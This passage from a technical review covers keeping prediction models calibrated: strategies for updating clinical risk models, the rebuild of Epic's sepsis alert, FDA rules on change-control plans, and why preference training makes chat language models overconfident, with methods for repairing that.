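*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes a closed testing procedure for choosing the smallest sufficient update. The owner first compares the original model with a full refit, and keeps the original unless the refit fits the new data significantly better. If it does, the owner compares the refit with an intercept update, then with an update of intercept and slope, and adopts the first one that fits about as well as the refit. If neither does, the owner adopts the refit.

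Schnellinger and colleagues compared this procedure with fixed policies on the lung-transplant model, whose predictions help decide who receives donor lungs. They built the model on 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009, 17.8% of whom died within a year, and updated it every quarter on patients from 2010 to 2015, 13.2% of whom died. They tested each update on the next quarter's patients.

| Policy | Numbers re-estimated per update | Brier score, using latest quarter | Calibration slope | Brier score, using latest eight quarters | Calibration slope |
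|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Intercept only | 1 | 0.113 | 0.76 | 0.113 | 0.80 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.113 | 0.92 |
| Closed testing | 1, 2 or 15 | 0.116 | 0.12 | 0.114 | 0.64 |
| Full refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.02 | 0.113 | 0.76 |

Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths, so a full refit had only four deaths for each parameter it estimated. The refitted predictions were far too extreme, and AUROC fell from 0.603 to 0.570. Closed testing did not prevent this, because five of its 12 updates were full refits. With eight quarters of data, refitting matched recalibration on the Brier score but never beat it.

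The result favours recalibration, but the model was weak. Predicting 13.2% for every patient would have scored about 0.115, better than the original model and almost as good as the recalibrated ones. A model with more informative risk factors might gain more from a refit. The comparison also used each patient's one-year outcome to update the model for the next quarter. In practice those outcomes arrive a year later, so every policy would have to rely on older data.

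The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test because treatments, vaccination and the virus changed within months. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) predicted whether patients admitted to a New York hospital group would survive 28 days. Survival was 77% among the early patients, whose data were used to build and first test the models, and 89% among the 25,677 admitted later. Without updates, the average gap between predicted and observed survival in their main model grew from 0.047 to 0.119, while AUROC fell only from 0.772 to 0.758.

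Levy and colleagues' updating system checks the model on the latest 2,000 patients, repeats the check every 500 patients and updates the model whenever the gap exceeds 0.03. Over the later patients, correcting the intercept alone cut the gap from 0.119 to 0.021, correcting the slope as well cut it to 0.016, and re-estimating the coefficients cut it to 0.014. They chose to correct the intercept and slope because this needs fewer patients than re-estimation and keeps the same predictors. For a model made of boosted decision trees, correcting the intercept alone was enough.

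A window of 2,000 patients contained about 220 deaths on average. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that even checking a model requires at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. At a kidney-injury rate of 6.2%, that means at least 1,600 admissions. A shorter window would react faster to a change but would also trigger updates in response to chance variation.

### Updating when performance slips

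Updating on a fixed schedule can waste effort in years when little changes and come too late after a sudden change. *Maintaining a National Acute Kidney Injury Risk Prediction Model* (Davis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) compared annual retraining with updates triggered by monitoring. The model predicted kidney injury after cardiac catheterization, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart. The study covered 90,295 VA procedures over six years.

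| Policy | Updates in six years | Observed injuries per 100 predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | None | 75 |
| Retrain every year | 5 retrainings | 94 |
| Update when monitoring calls for it | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations | 101 |

The VA used the model to judge quality of care by comparing the number of injuries in each of its 18 regions with the number predicted. Because the original model predicted too many, most regions appeared to do better than expected. With either kind of updating, 16 regions performed as expected, and two had more injuries than predicted and were getting worse.

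*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes how such monitoring works. The software updates a calibration curve as outcomes arrive. When the errors grow, it raises an alarm and selects the recent patients who reflect current conditions. A statistical test then uses those patients' data to choose between keeping the model and several forms of recalibration, with a preference for small changes. Over ten years of VA surgery, the system made two recalibrations to a model of death after an operation and six to a model of readmission.

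The system monitored calibration over all patients together, so it could miss problems in particular groups. Updates sometimes narrowed and sometimes widened the performance gaps between Black and White patients and between women and men.

Most hospitals do much less. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models in clinical use and found that developers had updated only 13% of them after implementation. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) points out that some hospitals may be unable to do more, because a commercial model's licence may forbid local recalibration or because a small hospital may have too few patients to tell drift from noise. The paper suggests pooling data between hospitals.

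### When doctors act on the prediction

Davis and colleagues built the 2003 kidney models years later from old records, so no doctor had acted on the models' predictions. When doctors do act on a model's predictions, they may prevent some of the injuries it predicted, which can make the model look miscalibrated.

Suppose a model correctly predicts that 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk of kidney injury without treatment. Doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 15%, and the treatment prevents half of the injuries. Only 100 patients are injured instead of 200, so the model appears to have predicted twice as many injuries as it should. If its owner recalibrates it on these outcomes, it will predict a 10% risk for the next 1,000 such patients. Doctors won't treat them because they fall below the cutoff, and 200 of them will be injured. The next recalibration would raise the predicted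 risk back to 20%, and doctors would start treating these patients again.

Effects of this size are realistic. In a trial at cardiac catheterization centres, a programme that used machine learning lowered the likelihood of kidney injury by 46%, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Machine-Learning Intervention Leads to Safer Cardiac Catheterization*. The trial gave each centre figures on how its performance compared, and Davis led the work to keep the algorithms accurate, as VUMC's *Machine learning aids injury prevention in cardiac cath labs* (2023) describes. A model refitted on the outcomes of patients who benefited from such a programme would greatly underestimate their underlying risk unless the refitting accounted for the programme.

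Feedback can also make a wrong prediction come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers a form of artificial lung support only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get the support, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on those deaths, the predicted chance falls to 0%. The retrained model would be well calibrated for patients who are refused support, but it could not show whether support would have saved them.

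Observed outcomes alone are not enough to distinguish these effects from ordinary drift. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the ratio of observed to predicted readmissions may have started to fall in the last year of a four-year evaluation. Davis, Walsh and Matheny note that this could be due to either better care or worsening calibration.

Balcarcel and colleagues discuss several responses, including a trial in which a hospital group randomly assigns some of its units to use the model and others to work without it. Comparing the units shows whether the model helps patients, and the units without it also provide outcomes that its predictions have not influenced. But such trials are expensive and can take so long that the model is out of date before they finish.

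Another option is to predict each patient's risk under a stated treatment, such as the risk of kidney injury if doctors do not intervene. The 1,000 patients in the example would keep their predicted risk of 20% after an update, because the model would attribute the prevented injuries to treatment. Developers need a record of which treatment each patient received. Unless the data come from a randomized trial, they also need to have measured everything that influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors treated the patients who looked sickest and the records do not show how sick they looked, the model will underestimate the benefit of treatment.

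Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend recording how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If clinicians usually follow it and harm is rarer than predicted, the apparent overprediction may mean the model is working. Davis, Walsh and Matheny consider the updating problem unsolved because researchers developed the standard methods mainly on research databases. They call for new methods that can distinguish prevented harm from drift.

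## A sepsis alert that had to be rebuilt

Recalibration suited the kidney-injury models because they still ranked patients well, but the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model ranked patients so badly that its developer had to build a new one. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague, so hospitals want a warning before doctors would notice the condition. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model uses each patient's record to compute a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and it alerts staff when the score reaches a cutoff the hospital chose.

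In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their medical centre, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's cutoff of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). The researchers also plotted predicted against observed risks and found poor calibration.

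### Why rescaling could not rescue it

The Michigan counts show how little the alert separated patients:

| | Hospitalizations | Sepsis cases | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 6,971 | 843 | 12% |
| No alert | 31,484 | 1,709 | 5% |

With perfect recalibration, doctors would see an average risk of 12% for patients with an alert and 5% for the others. Both figures would be accurate, but the 1,709 missed patients would still be mixed in with almost 30,000 who never developed sepsis. Recalibration keeps the order of the scores, so the AUROC would stay at 0.63.

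Epic replied that the researchers had left out the tuning that should come before real use. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that the company called the cutoff low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and recommended a higher one for ward doctors and nurses. A higher cutoff would cause fewer false alarms, but it could only raise the share of missed cases, which was already 67%. Epic added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is a real benefit, though it amounts to one such patient for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

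### A label that recorded what doctors did

One source of the poor ranking was the training label, the record of which patients had sepsis and when. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted the cases hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. Epic also set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model did better by Epic's definition, and Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but he considered the definition imprecise and of little clinical use.

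With such a label, a patient whose sepsis nobody recognized counts as a patient without sepsis. A model can also score well on this label by detecting that doctors are already worried. If a doctor orders a blood culture at noon and antibiotics half an hour later, the culture order is an excellent predictor of the label but gives the doctor no new information. Version 1 even used antibiotics as a predictor. Recalibrating it against the same label would have produced accurate probabilities of the wrong event, namely that a hospital would treat and bill the patient for sepsis.

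Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model depended on doctors' suspicions, using 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations and a clinical definition of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, but 0.62 with only the scores from before a patient met the sepsis criteria. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when they also dropped every score that came after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis).

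Some of that last drop occurred because records contain less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's larger drop suggests that the orders mattered, but a better label alone would not have made early sepsis easy to predict.

### What version 2 changed

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, months before the Michigan results appeared. It released version 2 to customers in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, but *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) dates the release to November. The new version goes further than refitting the old coefficients, which was the largest update that most of the kidney and transplant studies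 considered.

Version 1 was a logistic regression with the same coefficients everywhere. Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. The trees can use combinations of signs, for example by counting a fast pulse mainly when blood pressure is low.

Epic also replaced the billing label with Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on a standard scale of organ failure. Researchers identify a suspected infection in the records by a culture order together with antibiotics.

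Finally, hospitals can train version 2 on their own patients. Version 1 performed unevenly across nine hospitals, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, took the design and list of inputs from Epic and fitted the model to about 250,000 of its own hospital stays and emergency visits.

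### Results at four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had trained version 2 on local records. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's cutoff at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Cutoff score | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Single scores at or above the cutoff that preceded sepsis |
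|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 14% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 24% |

Version 1, which ran silently on the same patients, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. With both versions set to catch 60% of cases, the new one gave 3 to 7 false alarms per true alarm, compared with 6 to 13 for version 1. The new version kept most of its accuracy on scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate tests, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.90.

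The sites still differed widely. Using Emory's cutoff of 37 at Michigan would miss more than 40% of cases. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops during a complicated hospital stay. Most cases at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, while most at the other two sites began later.

The AUROCs also leave out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the study excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that time. At Michigan this exclusion removed 30% of sepsis cases, so a cutoff that caught 60% of the rest would catch about 42% of all sepsis cases.

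Wong and colleagues plot calibration for each site but give no summary figure. Their other results allow a rough check. If the scores were calibrated percentages, sepsis would follow at least 37% of scores of 37 or higher. At Emory, where the cutoff was 37, it followed 14% of them. The percentage was also below the cutoff at the other three sites, though only by about one point at Michigan. Epic does not intend a version 2 score to be an absolute probability, but a doctor who sees 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 could easily read it as a 60% chance of sepsis.

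### One set of scores, three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues do give calibration figures. They took the version trained at Mass General Brigham and ran it on 198,494 encounters in 2024 without showing the scores to clinicians. They compared the scores with three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, SEP-1 (which US hospitals use for quality reporting) and ASE (which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance). The last column of the table uses cutoffs that balance missed cases against false alarms.

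| Definition | Sepsis rate | AUROC | ECE | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.05 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.07 | 6.8% |
| ASE | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 5.9% |

Calibration was best for Sepsis-3, the definition used for the training label, but Dutta and colleagues still call it relatively poor. An ECE of 0.05 is high for a condition as rare as sepsis. A useless model that gave every patient a risk of 0% would have an ECE of only 0.029 under Sepsis-3.

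All three ECEs are consistent with scores that overstate the risk of sepsis. An average score of about 8 would exceed the three sepsis rates by roughly 5, 7 and 6 percentage points, which matches the reported errors. Some of this overstatement probably comes from the analysis, which used each patient's highest score, because the highest of many scores tends to be too high.

Recalibration can correct scores that are consistently too high. After retraining, the hospital group had a model that ranked patients well and more than enough recent cases to fit a correction, provided it first settled on a definition of sepsis. But recalibration would not reduce the false alarms. Even at high cutoffs that few patients reached, no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis, so an accurate risk estimate would rarely be above 50%.

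### What retraining left unrepaired

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from local data, because Epic changed the model type and the label at the same time. Wong and colleagues could not test the general version, because all four systems in their study had trained the model locally. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using 31,951 hospitalizations at three other hospitals in the Boston area. Its AUROC per patient was 0.86, within the range of the locally trained versions. The new label and model type may therefore account for most of the gain, although a comparison between different hospitals cannot confirm this.

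In the same study, Tuttle and colleagues found a much weaker result for individual scores, which predicted sepsis in the next eight hours with an average AUROC of 0.62. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 over the same time span with the locally trained model. Local training may explain part of that difference, but the method may too, because Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and then averaged them.

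They argue that the usual analysis per patient makes the alert look more accurate than it is. It counts only a septic patient's scores from the eight hours before onset, so it leaves out earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also have shorter stays (a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), so they have fewer chances to set off a false alarm. There were 6 false alarms for every true one when counted per patient, and 24 when counted per score.

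Hospitals often mute repeated alerts, and Wong and colleagues recommend doing so to reduce the burden on staff. In the simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, muting further alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the average AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. An early false alarm can silence a later alert that would have been correct.

The new label still depends partly on what doctors do. Under Sepsis-3, a patient who never receives a culture and antibiotics does not count as a case, so training and testing both miss sepsis that nobody treats. An alert can also prompt the orders that then confirm it, a variant of the feedback problem in the kidney models. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, so a large feedback effect is unlikely. The silent test at Mass General Brigham avoided the problem. In that test, however, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89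 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first lactate order. Using only scores from before cultures or antibiotics made no difference.

Neither study tested whether the alerts help patients. Dutta and colleagues cite one before-and-after study of version 1, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alert was introduced. They warn that staff may have become more aware of sepsis and recorded milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone.

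A rebuilt model also helps only the hospitals that install it. According to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations were still using version 1.

### When a retrained model needs new approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, and some changes to such software require a new application, which would make frequent retraining slow and expensive. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how makers can get future updates approved in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the product, and the maker can then release the covered updates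 without a new application for each.

A plan for a sepsis alert might allow yearly retraining on a hospital's own records, with release only if AUROC and calibration on recent patients stay within stated limits. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that changes outside the plan still need a new submission. Epic's move to version 2 would have been much harder to describe in advance than a yearly refit, because it changed both the type of model and the definition of sepsis.

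These plans matter for sepsis alerts only if the alerts are devices, and the law exempts some software that advises health professionals. To be exempt, the software must work from ordinary medical information, not from images or continuous signals, support a professional's judgement without replacing it, and let the professional review the basis for its advice. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) covers a close parallel, software that predicts future heart problems from ordinary records and test results. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules on certain software of this kind, but the same software remains under its oversight if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

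A sepsis alert has a similarly short horizon, and CITI Program, which provides training in research rules, says the guidance includes sepsis alerts as examples of device software. The position isn't entirely clear, because National Law Review notes that the 2026 version dropped most of the earlier language that automatically treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, but kept it in at least one place. Most likely, hospital sepsis alerts are devices and could use a change control plan. However, the guidance isn't legally binding, and a plan covers only a product that its maker has submitted for review.

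## Chat models made overconfident by preference training

Training can also spoil a model's existing calibration. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) plots GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The ECE rose from 0.007 when the model had only learned to predict text to 0.074 after the further training that turned it into a chat model.

That further training, called post-training, usually starts with example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then uses human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often PPO, then adjusts the chat model so that its answers score higher. A shortcut called DPO trains the chat model directly on the comparisons.

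Pre-training on text uses log loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Training for reward does not favour matching them. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to one answer and 30% to another, and each is right that often on similar questions. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, giving the two answers in those proportions earns 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 on average, while always giving the first earns 0.70. Training for reward therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 100%, although that answer is still right only 70% of the time. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse and argue that it carries over to exam questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one option whether or not that option is right.

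Supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions. The ECE was already 0.149 after supervised fine-tuning. It rose to 0.251 after DPO and stayed there after a final round of reinforcement learning on answers that software can check.

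More recent open models show the same loss of calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six of them with their pre-trained versions on MMLU. Post-training raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised average ECE from 0.062 to 0.193. Putting the questions in the chat format that users normally see raised ECE further, to 0.220.

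### Three ways to read a language model's confidence

All these figures come from token probabilities, the numbers a model computes for each possible next piece of text. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Free text is harder, because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer but each gets only part of the probability. A researcher can instead show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "True". In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), this probability tended to stay near 50% unless the prompt included some worked examples.

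Another method is to ask the same question many times and group the answers by meaning. If seven of ten answers are Canberra, the confidence is 70%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that pre-trained models, even small ones, are also well calibrated by this measure if they answer without writing out their reasoning first. A version of Mistral 7B trained with DPO was badly calibrated, while the pre-trained and supervised versions did better. The drawback is that ten answers take ten times as much computing as one.

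The third reading is verbalized confidence, which users can get by asking. The model produces "90%" in the same way as any other text, and nothing in ordinary training ties the figure to its token probabilities or to how often its answers agree. Correcting one reading can therefore leave another unchanged. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that models still used confident phrases more often than hedges when their temperature was raised to the maximum, which flattens the token probabilities.

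Written reasoning can also make different measures of a model's confidence disagree. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) lists it, alongside reinforcement learning, as a threat to calibration. This is probably because once a model has written "so the answer must be B", it gives B a probability close to 100%, however weak the argument was. Repeated sampling would show that other attempts reached a different answer.

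The measured calibration error can depend heavily on how the model expresses its confidence. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.109 from the probabilities the model assigned to the four options and 0.113 from the probability it assigned to "True". The ECE was 0.414 when the model had to state a percentage for each option and 0.451 when it had to choose a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

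### Reward models that favour confident wording

Preference collapse explains overconfident token probabilities, but not why a model would write "90%" when it is right half the time. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose that reward models give confident wording a higher score whatever the quality of the answer. They took about 3,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer already marked as better, and added a high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence score to each answer. The table shows how often each reward model gave the higher score to the answer described. ArmoRM is a widely available reward model, Llama-3-RM is the one they used in their own training runs, and Tulu-2-DPO is a chat model whose probabilities can serve as a reward.

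| Answer with the higher score | ArmoRM | Llama-3-RM | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer over worse, no confidence stated | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Better answer with high confidence over the same answer with low | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| Worse answer with high confidence over the same answer with low | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| Worse answer with high confidence over better answer with low | 59% | 52% | 36% |

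The third row is the strongest evidence. About nine times out of ten, the two ordinary reward models scored a bad answer higher when it expressed high confidence, which is reasonable only for good answers. The bias was much weaker in the DPO model. "Worse" in these pairs doesn't always mean factually wrong, so some of the high scores may have been deserved. The result fits an earlier test in *Relying on the Unreliable*, where another reward model gave average scores of 4.0 to plain statements, 0.8 to emphatically confident ones and −1.9 to hedged ones. That model penalized hedging most, but it did not reward added emphasis.

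Leng and colleagues tried two changes to training, neither of which needs answers marked right or wrong. The first, PPO-M, corrects the reward model. The model trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other, with a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each. It learns to score the confident copy higher for the better answer and the unconfident copy higher for the worse one. After this correction, Llama-3-RM scored the confident copy of a worse answer higher 38% of the time, down from 94%.

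The second change, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence s (on a scale from 0 to 1), scores the remaining answer, and compares that score r with a running average r̄ of recent scores:

reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Suppose the average score is 1. An answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%, so low confidence gets the higher reward when the answer is poor.

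They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and tested each on six datasets, with and without written reasoning. Compared with ordinary PPO, PPO-C lowered the ECE in all 24 comparisons and PPO-M in 23. Accuracy stayed about the same. On school mathematics problems with written reasoning, Llama's ECE fell from 0.257 with ordinary PPO to 0.191 with PPO-M and 0.155 with PPO-C. On professional exam questions, its ECE was 0.431 with ordinary PPO and still 0.380 with PPO-C.

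Stated confidence remained a poor guide to which answers were right, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.70. The form of PPO-C's reward may be part of the reason. The reward changes linearly with stated confidence, so it is not a proper scoring rule: an answer likely to score above average gets the highest reward when the model states 100% confidence, rather than the answer's true chance of being right. PPO-C also judges quality by the reward model's score, and reward models can give wrong answers high scores.

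It is less certain how much of the overconfidence comes from reward bias. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but in their results ECE rose in only 11 of the 24 comparisons with the supervised models, partly because accuracy improved. However, the training prompts in their ordinary PPO runs never asked for a confidence score. When they added such requests and kept the biased reward model, ECE was higher than with ordinary PPO in 15 of 24 comparisons, nine of them for Llama. On common-sense questions with written reasoning, Llama's ECE rose from 0.177 to 0.265. The bias can worsen calibration, but how much depends on the model and on what the training prompts ask for.

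### Repairs that leave the model alone

Developers who already have an overconfident chat model can choose among several repairs. The table lists what each one takes.

| Repair | Labelled data | Access to the model | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | Yes | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Asking for a probability | No | Ordinary chat | One more question |
| Pre-trained model as reference | No | Token probabilities | Running a second model on sample questions |
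| A temperature for each token | Yes, but general conversations will do | Internal signals | Training and running one extra layer |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Yes | All parameters | Further training of the model |

Dividing all the scores by a single temperature works well for preference collapse, because the training has mostly exaggerated differences that were already there. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of a preference-trained model on three different tests. That temperature turns a 99% to 1% choice between two answers into 86% to 14%. The paper warns that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no single temperature can undo.

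The data used to fit the temperature also matter. *Calibrating Language Models With Adaptive Temperature Scaling* fitted a single temperature on general conversations and found that it barely helped Llama 2 7B, lowering its ECE on MMLU from 0.298 to 0.270. Most tokens in a conversation are ordinary connecting words, so they dominate the fit, while the few tokens that carry an answer need a larger correction. The paper's own method adds a layer that uses the model's internal signals to predict a temperature for each token. For tokens the model gets wrong, the training target is equal probability for every possible token, which teaches the layer to lower confidence there. Trained on the same conversations, the layer reduced Llama's ECE on MMLU to 0.125. The gain was smaller elsewhere, such as for Qwen 7B on trivia questions, where the ECE was 0.269 with one temperature and 0.254 with the adaptive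 method.

Asking the model for a probability needs no technical access. In 2023 it looked like the best option for chat models, because researchers found that the probabilities ChatGPT and GPT-4 stated were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Results on later models are less encouraging. Luo and colleagues tried it on four, and it lowered the ECE of only one, Llama 3 70B, from 0.129 to 0.112. For Yi-1.5 34B, the ECE rose from 0.162 to 0.272.

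Luo and colleagues' own method uses the pre-trained model's good calibration in place of labelled answers. They give both models the same unlabelled questions and choose the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the pre-trained model's. The important step is to leave out every question on which the models choose different answers. If the chat model picks A, and the pre-trained model picks B and gives A only 15%, that 15% is a poor estimate of how often the chat model is right, since post-training usually improves accuracy. With four options, the best match for such a question is an infinite temperature, so including many of them would make the chat model underconfident.

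The reference can be a different, much smaller model. Using Gemma 3 12B as the reference reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070. On MMLU, the method cut the ECE of Gemma's own chat version from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly better than the 0.097 from a temperature fitted on the few labelled questions available for each subject. One weakness is that questions on which two models agree are probably easier than average, so the fitted temperature may be too low for the hard ones.

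All the temperature methods change a number that users never see unless the developer displays it. The chatbot's wording stays as confident as before.

### Fine-tuning for calibration

The most demanding repair changes the model itself. Xiao and colleagues took four preference-trained models and trained them further on 3,000 exam questions with known answers, which they call calibration-aware fine-tuning. They argue that it helps because learning the subject greatly lowers confidence in wrong answers and only slightly raises confidence in right ones. The ECE fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065, and accuracy rose slightly. The quality of ordinary conversation held up, with GPT-4 as judge choosing the fine-tuned model's answers over the original's 46% to 62% of the time.

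Temperature scaling did better against this method than those figures suggest. The table gives the ECE on questions from the same exams as the training set and on a science exam outside the training set.

| Model | Same exams: original | One temperature | Fine-tuned | New exam: original | One temperature | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
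| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning did better on the familiar exams, but on the new one it was clearly better for only two of the four models. Xiao and colleagues also measured calibration over all four options instead of just the chosen answer. By that measure, the single temperature calibrated every model better than calibration-aware fine-tuning did on the familiar exams.

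They also ask whether calibrating a model has to make it less accurate. Their theory sets a threshold at the highest accuracy that a given model design could reach with an ECE of exactly zero. Suppose the threshold is 60%. A model below it is in the "calibratable regime", where training can bring its ECE to zero without lowering its accuracy. A model above it is in the "non-calibratable regime", where its ECE cannot reach zero and developers have to trade calibration against accuracy. A reasonably trained model should have an ECE of at most twice its distance from the threshold, which is 0.10 at 55% or 65% accuracy.

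According to Xiao and colleagues, preference-trained models usually fall below the threshold, so the fine-tuning did not reduce their accuracy. To raise a model above the threshold, they also trained it to predict the text of the questions. Llama's accuracy rose from 62% to 83% on the familiar exams, but only from 78% to 80% on the new exam. This version needed an explicit penalty on calibration error. The training repeatedly groups questions by confidence, measures each group's accuracy and moves the model's confidence towards it. Even so, the ECE was 0.090, well above the 0.024 from the simpler fine-tuning. Accuracy reached 90% without the penalty, but calibration was poor. When trained on the penalty alone, the model drifted to random guessing, which has an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

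The distinction is hard to use in practice because nobody knows where the threshold lies for a real model, a question Xiao and colleagues leave open. The limit applies only to the model's own probabilities, so a separate recalibration function could still bring the ECE to zero without changing any answers.

### Where newer models stand

The leading chat models are no longer uniformly overconfident. In Confidence Bench, a July 2026 test, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models to state a probability with each answer. Five scored worse than a calibrated guesser. The 200 questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day.

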